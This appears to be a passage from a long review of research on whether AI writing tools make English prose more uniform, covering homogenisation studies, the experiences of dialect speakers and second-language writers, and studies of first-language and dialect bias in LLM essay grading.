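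The Reddit test also used 20 months of history, which the researchers interpret as a sign that Reddit's writers adopted AI more slowly than computer scientists did. But the test used all the previous 20 months together, so that number does not measure a delay. And 59 of the 83 months came before ChatGPT, when people probably wrote most of the texts that Binoculars flagged, so part of the link may be between how predictable human writing is and how uniform it is.

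A slow start does not count strongly against homogenisation, because partial adoption can temporarily increase variation. Suppose human texts have a variance of 1 and AI-edited texts have a variance of 0.7, but the average AI-edited text scores one point higher. If a fifth of all texts are AI-edited, the total variance is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 1.10

The last term is the variance between the two kinds of text. Total variance has risen by 10 per cent, but it would fall to 0.7 if everyone used AI. Something similar could have happened in the real collections, whose average scores rose after ChatGPT's release.

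The five features also cannot show whether writers' ideas converged along with their style. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines the two separately in computer programs. After ChatGPT's release, programmers' submissions grew more alike in syntax but not in meaning. Programmers also increasingly chose 42 as the arbitrary number that starts a random-number generator. Program syntax is not much like prose style, so this is only indirect evidence about writing.

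### News in English and 33 other languages

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) found no similar change in online news from 20 English-speaking countries. It compared 33,020 articles from 2018 with 29,047 from 2024. The average type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) within a moving window of 50 words went from 0.880 to 0.881, a change about as large as the difference between two halves of a single year's articles. A second measure of vocabulary also barely changed. The third, MTLD, rose from 214 to 255, so the vocabulary of individual articles had become more varied.

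These results are weak evidence against homogenisation, because all three measures describe vocabulary within an article, not differences between articles. Fitterer and colleagues themselves doubt that such measures can detect homogenisation in a large collection. Calculating how much the scores varied between articles would have been closer to what Sourati and colleagues did.

They did find that the words LLMs overuse rose from 0.230 to 0.347 per cent of all words. Their list of these words came from biomedical abstracts, so it may have missed words that LLMs overuse mainly in news.

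In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) built a separate word list for each language from news published in 2020 and 2021. Juzek had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 sentences per language from their first halves and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Juzek then took the 20 words the model overused most in each language and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release.

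Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the AI-favoured words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Their use rose by an average of 15.1 per cent across all 34. Comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally often, fell by 4.5 per cent. The AI-favoured words rose by 89 per cent in Romanian, 71 per cent in German and 26 per cent in English, but fell by 33 per cent in Persian, 30 per cent in Japanese and 22 per cent in Korean.

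Some of these differences may arise because the news archive's mix of sources changes from year to year, and its sentences lack the labels researchers would need to correct for this. Juzek mentions this as a possible reason for the falls, but it could equally have produced some of the rises. In the ten languages with records back to 2012, the words Juzek tracked were fairly stable or rising slowly before 2022 and rose much faster afterwards, which is better evidence of a connection with AI.

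Words with similar meanings appeared on many of the lists. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight", such as German "betonen" and Spanish "subrayar", were among the 200 most overused words in 24 languages. LLMs may therefore be encouraging the same habits in people who write in different languages, although Juzek points out that this does not show that languages are becoming more similar overall.

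Word counts also do not show that articles within a language have become more alike. The frequency of "emphasize" could rise by the same amount whether it replaces some of journalists' many uses of "say", which would make their choice of verbs more varied, or replaces a dozen rarer verbs, which would make it less varied.

### Scientific English by country

Three studies of scientific writing seem to disagree about whether authors from non-English-speaking countries now write more like native speakers.

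*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports convergence on American usage. The researchers analysed 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They started from a list of words associated with AI, such as "delve", and kept those that had at least quadrupled in frequency within a scientific field. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained one of these words. They then used embeddings to measure how similar each paper was to American papers from the same field and year.

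Between 2022 and 2024, AI-assisted papers from non-English-speaking countries moved 0.4 per cent closer to the American papers, relative to other papers from those countries, a shift of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift was larger for teams based in a single country, for countries whose languages are further from English, and in lower-impact journals, where authors may have less access to professional editing.

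The embeddings reflect topic as well as style. Similarity to American papers fell in the life sciences in 2023, for example, probably because researchers were writing less about Covid. Filimonovic and colleagues compared papers within the same journal and year, which removes much but not all of this problem. The AI-assisted group also changed over time. In 2021 it consisted of authors who happened to like words such as "delve", but by 2024 it included many who had used ChatGPT.

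When the researchers required two AI-associated words instead of one to identify AI users, convergence disappeared in 2023 and was smaller in 2024. This raises further doubt about whether AI caused the convergence. If it did, and the stricter rule was better at picking out AI users, one would expect stronger convergence.

*Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured individual linguistic features in 823,798 arXiv abstracts from 2014 to 2023. It classed authors as native or non-native English speakers by the country where the first author had published most. Before ChatGPT, native authors scored higher on lexical complexity, a group of measures that includes word length and the share of nouns, verbs and other content words. In 2023, the gaps in word length, share of content words and clause length all narrowed.

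Lin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They compared 2.47 million abstracts by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions with 331,000 by authors with English names at American or British ones. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change from the other's to cancel out any trend common to both. In 2024, the Chinese authors' words grew about 0.1 letters longer relative to the other group's, or one extra letter in every ten words. Their abstracts also showed a relative shift towards more nouns, adjectives and verbs, shorter sentences and fewer dependent clauses.

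The researchers call this a divergence, but the method shows only that one group changed more than the other. Whether the gap between them grew depends on where each group started. The table gives averages for 2020 to 2024 from the paper's supplement. Its last two columns show how the relative change in 2024 probably affected each gap.

| Feature | Chinese authors | US and UK authors | Relative change for Chinese authors | Likely effect on the gap |
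|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, share of words | 32% | 28% | Up | Wider |
| Adjectives, share of words | 12% | 10% | Up | Wider |
| Dependent clauses, share of clauses | 11% | 16% | Down | Wider |
| Verbs, share of words | 10% | 11% | Up | Narrower |
| Words per sentence | 25.6 | 24.7 | Down | Narrower |

This comparison is only a rough guide, because the averages are not adjusted for subject and most of the American and British papers were in the social sciences. It suggests that the two groups moved apart on some features and closer together on others.

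The same shift towards an LLM's style can narrow or widen the gap between native and non-native authors. Suppose native authors average 5.5 letters per word and the LLM averages 6. One group of non-native authors starts at 5 and moves halfway to the LLM's average, which brings it to 5.5 and closes the gap. Another group starts at 5.5 and also moves halfway, which brings it to 5.75 and opens a gap.

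The real results for word length fit this pattern. The non-native authors studied by Bao and colleagues started behind native authors and caught up. The Chinese authors in the larger study were already about one percentile ahead in 2023 and seven percentiles ahead by 2024. The two studies also cover different years and subjects, but their findings don't contradict each other.

### Native English or the model's English

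In the polishing experiments by Lin and colleagues, native speakers' abstracts also gained longer words and simpler sentences. The LLMs' academic style therefore differs from the native speakers' own, since polishing should otherwise have had little effect on the style of their abstracts.

Native speakers seem to be picking up that style too. Bao and colleagues counted AI-favoured adjectives, such as "comprehensive" and "innovative", in 10,000 computer science abstracts per group from each of 2022 and 2023. They report a rise of 12.1 per cent for native authors and 13.4 per cent for non-native authors. However, the same table shows the native authors' count rising from 3,567 to 4,058, which is 13.8 per cent, so the two groups changed by almost the same amount. AI-favoured adverbs rose by 9.2 per cent among non-native authors and 7.4 per cent among native authors.

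Filimonovic and colleagues repeated their analysis with only American papers from 2021 as the comparison, before any author could have used ChatGPT, and the results were similar. AI-assisted papers therefore moved closer to older American writing, and not just to the writing of American authors who had started using the same tools.

But all the benchmarks in that study are American, so it can't show whether the papers moved just as close to British writing. It also leaves out papers written entirely in English-speaking countries. If AI-assisted American papers also moved closer to the American average, the tools may be pulling everyone towards typical academic prose rather than distinctively American prose.

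An LLM's academic style probably resembles American scientific English more than many non-native authors' unaided writing does, while having habits of its own. A non-native author who adopts it can sound more like a native speaker in some ways and less in others.

### Who adopts AI writing fastest

Scientists in countries with lower English proficiency have adopted AI writing fastest, at least in biomedicine. For *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed more than two million full papers from 2021 to 2024. They statistically estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in large groups of papers, without classifying each paper.

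The estimated share rose from 3.8 to 19.3 per cent in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7 to 17.1 per cent in English-speaking countries. The starting figures are probably mostly error, since they predate ChatGPT, so the rises of 15.5 and 11.4 percentage points are more informative than the final levels.

Differences between individual countries were larger. From 2021–2022 to 2023–2024, the average share rose by 3.5 points in the Netherlands, which ranks first for English proficiency, and by 10.2 points in China, which ranks 91st. Across all countries, the correlation between proficiency and the rise in AI writing was −0.65.

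Junior and less-cited scientists adopted AI writing faster than senior and highly cited ones, and scientists at lower-ranked institutions adopted it faster than those at top-ranked ones. Among first authors in non-English-speaking countries, however, seniority and citations made little difference. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because first authors usually write the initial draft, where the language barrier is greatest for everyone.

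These differences in adoption match the differences in style that Lin and colleagues found. Japanese and Korean authors changed about as much as Chinese authors in 2024, relative to native speakers, while German and French authors changed little or inconsistently. Heavier use of AI could explain the larger changes. But country is an imperfect guide to first language, and the adoption study would put a Chinese scientist in Boston or a British scientist in Shanghai in the wrong group.

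### AI text on the web

Estimates of AI text on the wider web vary widely. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10 per cent of them. Many of the other pages were too old to contain any. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 per cent.

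That second figure is less certain. Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, says only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date that a program can read. The 35 per cent therefore comes from at most about 1,500 pages, which may not be typical of the web. The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them probably by mistake.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 per cent of all pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used the same detector, along with a second one for English, on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. Most of the gap between their estimate and Pew's lower figure probably comes from their correction for AI text that the detectors miss, and from different rules about which pages to include. Pew's restriction to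 English doesn't explain the gap, because AI text is more common on English pages than on others.

AI text is also spread unevenly. In the larger study, it appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, but on 11.6 per cent of pages on the most connected sites. In Pew's samples from early 2026, the detector flagged about 9 per cent of .com pages and about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. A study based mainly on university or government texts would therefore miss most of the change.

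### AI use, changes in who writes, and older trends

The average web page can change even if no one changes how they write, because some AI-written pages would not exist without AI. On Reddit, by contrast, the variance among stories would fall if the forum's most unusual writers left after 2022, perhaps because they disliked reading AI stories, even if everyone who stayed wrote exactly as before.

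The mix of scientific authors also changed between 2020 and 2024, as the share of papers from English-speaking countries fell and China's share grew. Researchers can test whether this shift explains changes in the writing by following the same authors over time. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same first author, the relative increase in word length for Chinese authors was 0.114 letters, slightly more than the 0.094 they found when comparing papers in the same journal. A change in who was publishing therefore doesn't explain the increase.

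Tracking the same authors over time does not rule out older trends, some of which run in the same direction as the effects of LLMs. In *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, vocabulary has become more complex since 1950, while sentences have become simpler since about the end of the 1990s. Bao and colleagues found that arXiv abstracts had been getting denser in content words and simpler in grammar for years before ChatGPT. Traces of authors' first languages may also have begun to fade before then.

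The interrupted time series assumes that any older trend would have continued in a straight line. If the variance of arXiv abstracts was already falling faster each year, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute part of that acceleration to ChatGPT. They could check for this by repeating the analysis with a false release date, such as November 2020, and only data from before the real release. If the slope also became steeper after the false date, the result for the real date would be less convincing.

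It is still hard to establish who used AI. Counts of typical AI words are unreliable evidence because both models and writers change. In Pew's samples of pages published since ChatGPT's release, the rate of AI-favoured vocabulary fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000 words between late 2025 and early 2026, while the rate of em dashes rose from 8.6 to 11.2 and the detector flagged more pages. Newer models may use fewer of the listed words, or writers may have learned to delete them. People can also pick up AI-favoured words from their reading without ever using an LLM.

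Detectors do not solve this problem for lightly edited text. Lin and colleagues tried four of them on 100 scientific abstracts from 2020 and on versions that LLMs had polished. On average, the detectors flagged 13 per cent of the human abstracts and missed 86 per cent of the polished ones. Researchers mostly have to ask writers whether they used AI and what they used it for.

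## Surveys and interviews with affected writers, and the dispute over what is lost

Asking people how they use AI can also reveal what they think of the text it produces. Counting dialect markers can show that a model deleted "kindly", but not how the writer felt about the change. Researchers have begun to ask writers about this, mostly in small studies of people who already use the tools.

### Black users of AI writing tools

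In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them write. They recruited participants through the lead researcher's social media, group chats and university channels. All 13 had used AI writing tools before, ten had at least a bachelor's degree and twelve were under 35.

Each participant spent three minutes writing a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend. They discussed the corrections Google Docs suggested, and then ChatGPT continued the story, with instructions to keep the writer's tone and vernacular.

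Many of the complaints were about ordinary correction tools. Autocorrect changed slang in messages to friends, and spellcheckers underlined Black people's names in red. One woman expected the software to change "fleek" to "flake" and concluded that it "wasn't built for us". Another said such corrections make Black people feel that "we don't use proper English". A larger dictionary would prevent some of these problems. Names and slang aren't part of AAE grammar, so the interviews provide little evidence of how people react when an LLM replaces a grammatical construction such as habitual "be".

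ChatGPT's imitation divided the group. One woman gave it an "A for effort", although it didn't sound like her. Another found it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the speech of Black characters in films from the 1970s. But two men wanted the software to use more AAE.

Many participants also valued help with professional writing. One thought AI could help job applicants pass automated screening and get a "foot through the door". Her parents, who speak English as a second language, dictate messages and correct them using the same kind of underlining that other participants resented. Another participant said that people use Grammarly to sound more intelligent and end up sounding "like a Caucasian person".

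### When AAE speakers want a model to use AAE

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE. The survey described seven situations, including a customer-service chatbot, an online course, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each, respondents could choose SAE, AAE, automatic matching of the user's dialect, a switch that the user controls, or no preference.

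Most favoured either SAE or the switch. They leaned towards SAE for email but were more willing to let the software match their dialect in text messages. The same person may therefore want AAE in one message and not in another, so no single default will suit them. But the survey covered only which variety a model should produce. Someone who wants an assistant to answer in SAE may still object when it edits their own AAE.

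The researchers also had 228 Black Americans rate continuations of real interviews and tweets in AAE, without telling them whether a person or an LLM had written each one. The table shows average agreement with two statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Writer | Contains AAE features: interviews / tweets | Mocks AAE: interviews / tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.18 / −0.57 | −0.88 / −0.79 |
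| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 / 0.99 | −0.57 / −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 / 0.57 | −0.46 / 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 / 0.66 | −0.74 / −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as real speech. But in every case, raters saw more AAE features in the models' text than in the human text, which may mean that the models exaggerated the dialect. Raters were also slightly more inclined to see mockery in the models' text, although the difference was statistically significant only for Llama's tweets. The prompts also helped the models by including two to five samples of real AAE.

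Participants in the interview study may have been harsher because they were judging an imitation of themselves. A text can sound like something a Black American might write without sounding like the participant whose story it continues.

### Students and scientists who write in a second language

*Writing with AI at the Margins* reports a survey of 102 students and 25 faculty members at a minority-serving institution, a US college where many students belong to ethnic minorities. Of the students, 64 per cent used AI for revision and 21 per cent used it to complete assignments. Multilingual students valued its help with the grammar of standard academic English. Students also worried that it could weaken their voices and make writing from different cultures more alike. Faculty thought 68 per cent of students had AI write whole drafts, so either faculty overestimated this use or some students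 did not admit to it.

A larger survey found a similar preference for help with form. For *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at a public minority-serving university and interviewed 14. The most common uses were correcting grammar and refining text. On a seven-point agreement scale, students rated using AI to improve grammar and style at 4.39 and using it to be original at 3.03. Hossain did not compare students by first language, so the survey can't show whether L2 writers wanted anything different.

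Smaller studies describe the trade-off in more detail. In *Resisting Homogenization in EAL Writing Education*, Sun (2026) used screen recordings, drafts and interviews to follow Chinese students writing in English. AI made their writing more fluent and efficient, and Sun weighs this gain against the loss of linguistic and cultural diversity. *Writing back with AI* (2026) describes nine bilingual Arab students in the United Arab Emirates who at first trusted AI's authority, grew uncomfortable with its standardised norms and then adapted how they used it. The researchers set out to study "language decolonization" and chose the nine from 32 volunteers, partly by their answers to a screening survey. The study shows that some students change their minds in this way, but it doesn't measure how common this is.

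Scientists describe similar compromises. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025), a researcher who writes in English as an additional language reports using a version of ChatGPT customised to their own style. The researcher says such tools let authors concentrate on ideas, but warns that they may favour Western-style English. In *Negotiating identity in the age of ChatGPT*, Hu, Zhou and Hashim studied non-native researchers' experiences and suggest that such choices involve the researchers' values and their institutions' expectations as well as their English.

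Satisfaction alone is a poor guide to whether people have lost something. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the heavy users were satisfied with their essays but felt that the essays sounded less like them. They also reported struggling with the writing as much as people who worked alone.

### The equal-access argument

One argument for AI editing starts from the premise that requiring standard English shuts some writers out. *Science over language* cites figures from a survey of environmental scientists by Amano and colleagues, carried out before most researchers used AI. Scientists from countries with low English proficiency took 51 per cent longer to write an article than native speakers. Journals were 12.5 times more likely to ask them to improve their English, and rejected their papers over language 2.6 times as often.

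The second premise is that requiring fluent English excludes people for a bad reason. *AI in transplantation*, a medical commentary, argues that science has long treated fluent English as a sign of intellectual merit. A clumsily written paper can describe a sound experiment, and a journal that rejects the paper for its prose loses that experiment. The premise is less convincing when reviewers can't tell what the writing means, since they then have a legitimate reason to object.

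The third premise is that AI offers access at low cost. Times Higher Education's *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem* puts the price of a standard edit of an 8,000-word article at about $1,000, compared with $25 a month for a set of academic AI tools. But authors who use AI instead of a human editor are more likely to have to catch serious mistakes themselves. Hossain cites an argument by Warschauer and others that less proficient writers are more likely to trust AI uncritically, so those who need the most help may be least able to check it. A writer with weak English could easily miss an edit like the one in which Claude Haiku reversed the student's claim about self-driving cars.

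If the premises hold, convergence reduces disadvantage, because everyone will soon be able to write the English that editors and graders reward, and nobody will lose marks for having grown up without it.

However, the premises support giving writers access to standard English, which need not take away their choice to write differently. An Indian scientist could submit an article in standard English and still write "kindly do the needful" to colleagues. Even within one text, minimal correction can fix errors while leaving most traces of the writer's first language. The benefit comes from meeting the reader's requirements, and much of the convergence is an avoidable side effect.

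A defender of convergence could reply that some readers penalise any sign of difference, even a harmless one, so only complete convergence protects the writer. But the defender would then be accepting that those readers are prejudiced, which is the premise of the opposing argument.

### The erasure argument

Linguists use the term standard-language ideology for the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are faulty versions of it. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) applies the term to the output of LLMs. Critics of AI correction argue that this belief is a prejudice, because a departure from SAE need not be a mistake. One person interviewed by Basoah and colleagues made the same point by asking, "it's incorrect to who?" According to research described in *GenAI*, an essay on college writing, the supposed single correct form of academic English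 imitates the speech of the white middle class.

This premise is much stronger for established dialects than for learners' errors. The Hindi speaker who wrote "most of learners" was presumably aiming at standard English and would probably welcome the correction. But the premise does apply to traces of a first language that break no rule, such as the same writer's "As we know".

The next premise is that automatic correction strengthens the prejudice. Teachers differ in what they accept, but a popular tool can mark the same phrase as wrong for millions of people. One participant in Basoah and colleagues' interviews suggested that users assume AI is smarter than they are and start to doubt their own language. Another feared that children would learn there is only one way to speak. These fears are plausible, and some reflect real distress, but the interviews did not measure whether AI corrections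 make anyone more prejudiced.

Critics conclude that convergence hides the unfairness without removing it, and that the other varieties gradually disappear from public writing. Rios-Sialer argues that everyone loses as a result, because people at the margins of society produce much of its creative work.

But a writer who faces a grader tomorrow cannot wait for norms to change. A job applicant who keeps a double negative on principle may lose the job without changing the employer's views. Most people in that position would, understandably, use the tool.

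But critics can accept this, because they mainly want institutions and developers to change. The Times Higher Education article, by a non-native researcher, objects that AI leaves each individual to deal with the discrimination. Gruber (2026), in *AI Will Empower Non-Native English Writers to Master “Standard Academic English”*, proposes AI that reflects a wider range of Englishes. Queen's University's *Linguistic Justice in the Age of GenAI* suggests that rigid academic conventions may push students towards AI. Educators interviewed for TESL Ontario's *Bringing themselves into their writing* similarly saw plagiarism more as a response to pressure on learners to "hide" themselves than as laziness.

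If they are right, the popularity of grammar help is weaker evidence for the equal-access argument than it seems. A penalty for non-standard English gives people a reason to conform, as in the mathematical model, and their survey answers reflect that penalty. Researchers could ask students which edits they would still want if the grader ignored dialect and harmless traces of a first language. The answers would help distinguish wanting to write standard English from wanting to avoid losing marks.

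Both sides can give the individual writer much the same advice, but they disagree about the long-term effect on readers. Once anyone can produce polished English, graders may stop treating it as evidence of ability, or they may see so little of any other English that they become less tolerant of it.

### Fewer clues to identity

Some writers may want a tool to remove signs of who they are. Sandoval and colleagues cite research on linguistic profiling, in which people infer someone's race from their speech or writing and discriminate against them at work or school. They also cite Hofmann and others, who found that LLMs' prejudice against African American English affects how they judge people's employability and criminality.

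*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) suggests that dialect bias may be worse when a model compares candidates directly. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests whether LLMs that evaluate job candidates react to shibboleths, small habits of language that can reveal a person's background.

Text with fewer clues to a writer's first language is harder to use for profiling. GPT-4o could no longer identify most learners' first languages after their text was paraphrased, but minimal correction, which keeps more of the writer's voice, made little difference. Writers therefore have to choose between keeping their voice and protecting their privacy.

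Even heavy editing gives limited protection, because a CV still contains a name and a list of schools, and an online AI tool receives the unedited draft. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* cites a study by Lin and Zhu in which non-native speakers had significantly higher rates of LLM-assisted writing, so readers may also begin to take typical chatbot phrases as a sign of a non-native author.

### People who never use the tools

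In both the surveys and the interviews, many writers want help as well as control. They want a model to fix an email to an employer but not change a text to a friend. Steering methods and prompts that ask a model to preserve dialect provide some of this control, but not reliably.

Users' accounts cannot show how AI affects people who don't use it. Basoah and colleagues recruited only people who had used the tools. In Hossain's survey, 47 of the 361 students who answered a short open question refused to use AI on principle, for reasons that included its effect on the environment. But the survey's main scale sorted all 382 students into four types of AI user, so its headline results do not identify those who refused.

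These students still compete with classmates who use AI. An unedited essay may look worse beside thirty polished ones than it would have in 2021, or it may stand out as sincere. People who keep writing in dialect may also become easier to identify as others stop.

Students can't report these effects reliably, because they rarely see how a grader compares them with others. An experiment could measure the effects by randomly assigning graders to mark either a batch of AI-polished essays or a mixed batch, then giving both groups the same unedited essays by AAE speakers and L2 writers. Lower marks from the first group would show that other people's use of AI can harm writers who don't use it.

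## Studies of essay grading

Wording affects the marks that essays receive, and the spread of AI-polished English could make those marks unfair in three ways. Human or automated graders may penalise features of a dialect or a second language that do not make the writing worse. Polishing may hide what students can do by themselves, so that a mark reflects the tool instead of the construct, the ability a test is meant to measure. Graders may also favour prose that sounds like an LLM's, which would put students who write without help at a disadvantage.

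These problems can make each other worse. A student who loses marks for dialect has a good reason to polish the next essay with a language model, and as more students do this, their marks become a poorer measure of what they can do unaided.

### Measuring agreement with human graders

Researchers usually test automated essay scoring by comparing its scores with those of trained people. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones:

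QWK = 1 − D / R

D is the average squared difference between the human score and the machine score for the same essay. R is the average squared difference when every human score is paired with every machine score, which is the difference expected by chance. Suppose a person gives four essays 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a machine gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3. The scores differ by one point on one essay, so D is 0.25. R is 1.25, so QWK is 0.8. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

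The standardised mean difference shows whether the machine grades more generously or more strictly than people. It is the machine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, the machine's average is 0.25 points higher and the human scores have a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the standardised difference is 0.35. If this figure is positive for one group of writers and negative for another, the machine favours the first group relative to the human graders.

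QWK is less suitable for comparing groups because it depends on how widely each group's scores are spread. If most essays in a group deserve similar marks, R is small, and errors of the same size produce a lower QWK. Both measures also treat the human score as correct, so they can't detect a bias that the machine shares with the people who trained it.

### TOEFL scores by first language

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested an LLM on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test that many universities use for admissions. The essays were written in 2006 and 2007, before chatbots could have helped the writers, and included 1,100 by speakers of each of eleven languages. Gayed used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and trained it further on 480 other TOEFL essays with human scores. It scored the essays in half points up to 5. The public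 collection gives each essay's human score only as a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

The model put 78 per cent of the essays in the same band as the human graders, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70, and gave only two low-band essays a high score. But within every band it gave higher average scores to speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The European speakers' lead was smallest among low-band essays, at 0.21 points, and reached 0.33 points among medium-band essays and 0.30 among high-band ones.

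Such gaps matter most near a cut-off. Among essays that people had rated high, the model also rated 86 per cent of those by German speakers high, but only 52 per cent of those by Japanese speakers, and it rated the rest medium. Among essays that people had rated low, it gave a higher rating to 52 per cent of the European ones, compared with 34 per cent of the East Asian ones.

Compared with the average for their band, German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations higher and Hindi speakers 0.29 higher, while Italian speakers were about average. Arabic speakers scored 0.24 lower, and Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 lower. The pattern is not simply a preference for European languages, since Hindi speakers scored higher than Italian speakers. A lack of training examples does not seem to explain it either, because Chinese speakers wrote more of the 480 training essays than any other group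 and still scored below average for their band.

(German speakers also show why QWK can mislead. Theirs was the lowest of any group, at 0.53, although the model put 76.5 per cent of their essays in the right band, which is close to the overall rate. Hardly any German speakers had low-band essays, so their scores were less spread out.)

### Whether the bands hide real differences

The high band includes both essays that people scored 4 and essays they scored 5. The human graders put 43 per cent of the European essays in this band, compared with 22 per cent of the East Asian ones. A group with more strong writers will probably also have better essays within each band, in which case even an unbiased model would give that group higher scores. Gayed acknowledges that the data can't rule this out.

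A rough calculation suggests that real differences explain some but not all of the gap. If each group's human scores follow a bell curve that matches its shares of low, medium and high essays, the European average would be about 0.02 points above the East Asian average in the low band, 0.08 in the medium band and 0.15 in the high band. These differences are less than a tenth of the model's gap in the low band, about a quarter in the medium band and about half in the high band.

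The remainder may not be bias, because human scores contain errors too. A score of 3 is more likely to be too low if the writer comes from a stronger group, so a model that judges the essay independently may reasonably score it higher. Exact human scores would therefore help but not settle the question. A better check would be to have several new graders score a sample of the essays without knowing the writers' first languages, although even they might react to harmless traces of those languages.

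Gayed reports that Liu, Qi and Lu found a similar result with a version of GPT-3.5 trained to score essays. It gave higher scores than the human graders to all four language groups tested, and the gap was largest for German speakers, with a standardised mean difference of 0.29. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Gemma, but the essays came from the same TOEFL collection, so both results may reflect the same real differences in the essays.

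### GPT-4o's scores by first language and race

Many teachers would use a general chatbot rather than train a scoring model. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. The researchers had the model predict whether each writer was a native English speaker and, in a separate session, score the essay from 1 to 6. They compared its score with the one trained graders had given.

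When GPT-4o had guessed the writer's language background correctly, its average error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrongly or was unsure, its errors were about the same size for both groups. Differences by gender were small.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a link between recognising non-native writers and scoring them less accurately. But GPT-4o made its guesses in separate sessions from the scoring, so the guesses could not have influenced the scores directly. Essays it recognises as non-native probably contain more learner errors and may be harder for any grader to score. The average size of the scoring errors doesn't show whether the writers got too few marks or too many.

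The pattern was also inconsistent across topics. Two thirds of the 561 essays by non-native writers were about distance learning, and on two of the other five topics, GPT-4o's scoring errors after a correct guess were larger for native writers. Its guesses averaged 82 per cent accuracy across the six topics, but on five of them it would have done better by always answering "native".

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, used 541 essays by third and fourth graders to compare three LLMs with PEG, an older kind of scoring system that combines more than 800 measures of language. The LLMs received five sample essays with scores. The table shows their agreement with human graders.

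| Scorer | QWK, English learners | QWK, other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

All four systems agreed less with human scorers on English learners' essays. However, GPT-4o's squared errors were no larger for English learners than for other pupils, so its lower QWK probably means that the learners' scores were less spread out. PEG made significantly larger errors on the learners' essays. Among pupils with the same human score, the errors of all three LLMs differed slightly between English learners and other pupils, and English-learner status accounted for about 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the errors.

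There is less evidence on race. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors that GPT-4o and seven other LLMs made when scoring exam essays by Asian and non-Asian learners of English. The differences were mostly negligible but reached about 5 per cent for two kinds of writing, commentaries and suggestions. The ETS study by Badola and colleagues, which added synthetic essays to the training data, also found that a small scoring model treated racial groups much alike.

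None of these studies shows how GPT-4o grades African American English. A comparison of Asian and non-Asian learners has little to do with that dialect. For a clearer answer, researchers would have to change only the dialect of an essay.

### Adding multilingual features to the same essay

Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, used this approach to study features of multilingual writing. They took 5,875 essays by students in grades 7 to 10 and had a program make one of four kinds of change:

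- misspelling words
- replacing English nouns with Spanish ones ("Tierra" for "Earth")
- replacing English words with similar Spanish ones ("océano" for "ocean")
- mixing the two languages within a phrase ("en la Earth")

The program changed 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the words or phrases that each kind of change could apply to. GPT-4o then graded the essays from 0 to 100, with instructions to judge only the content and ignore language errors. It also graded each original essay twice, which showed how much a score varied when the essay stayed the same.

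All four changes lowered the average score relative to a second grading of the original, and larger doses generally lowered it more. Misspellings had the greatest effect, but a 20 per cent dose of them altered a fifth of all the words in an essay, while a 20 per cent dose of Spanish nouns altered only a fifth of the nouns.

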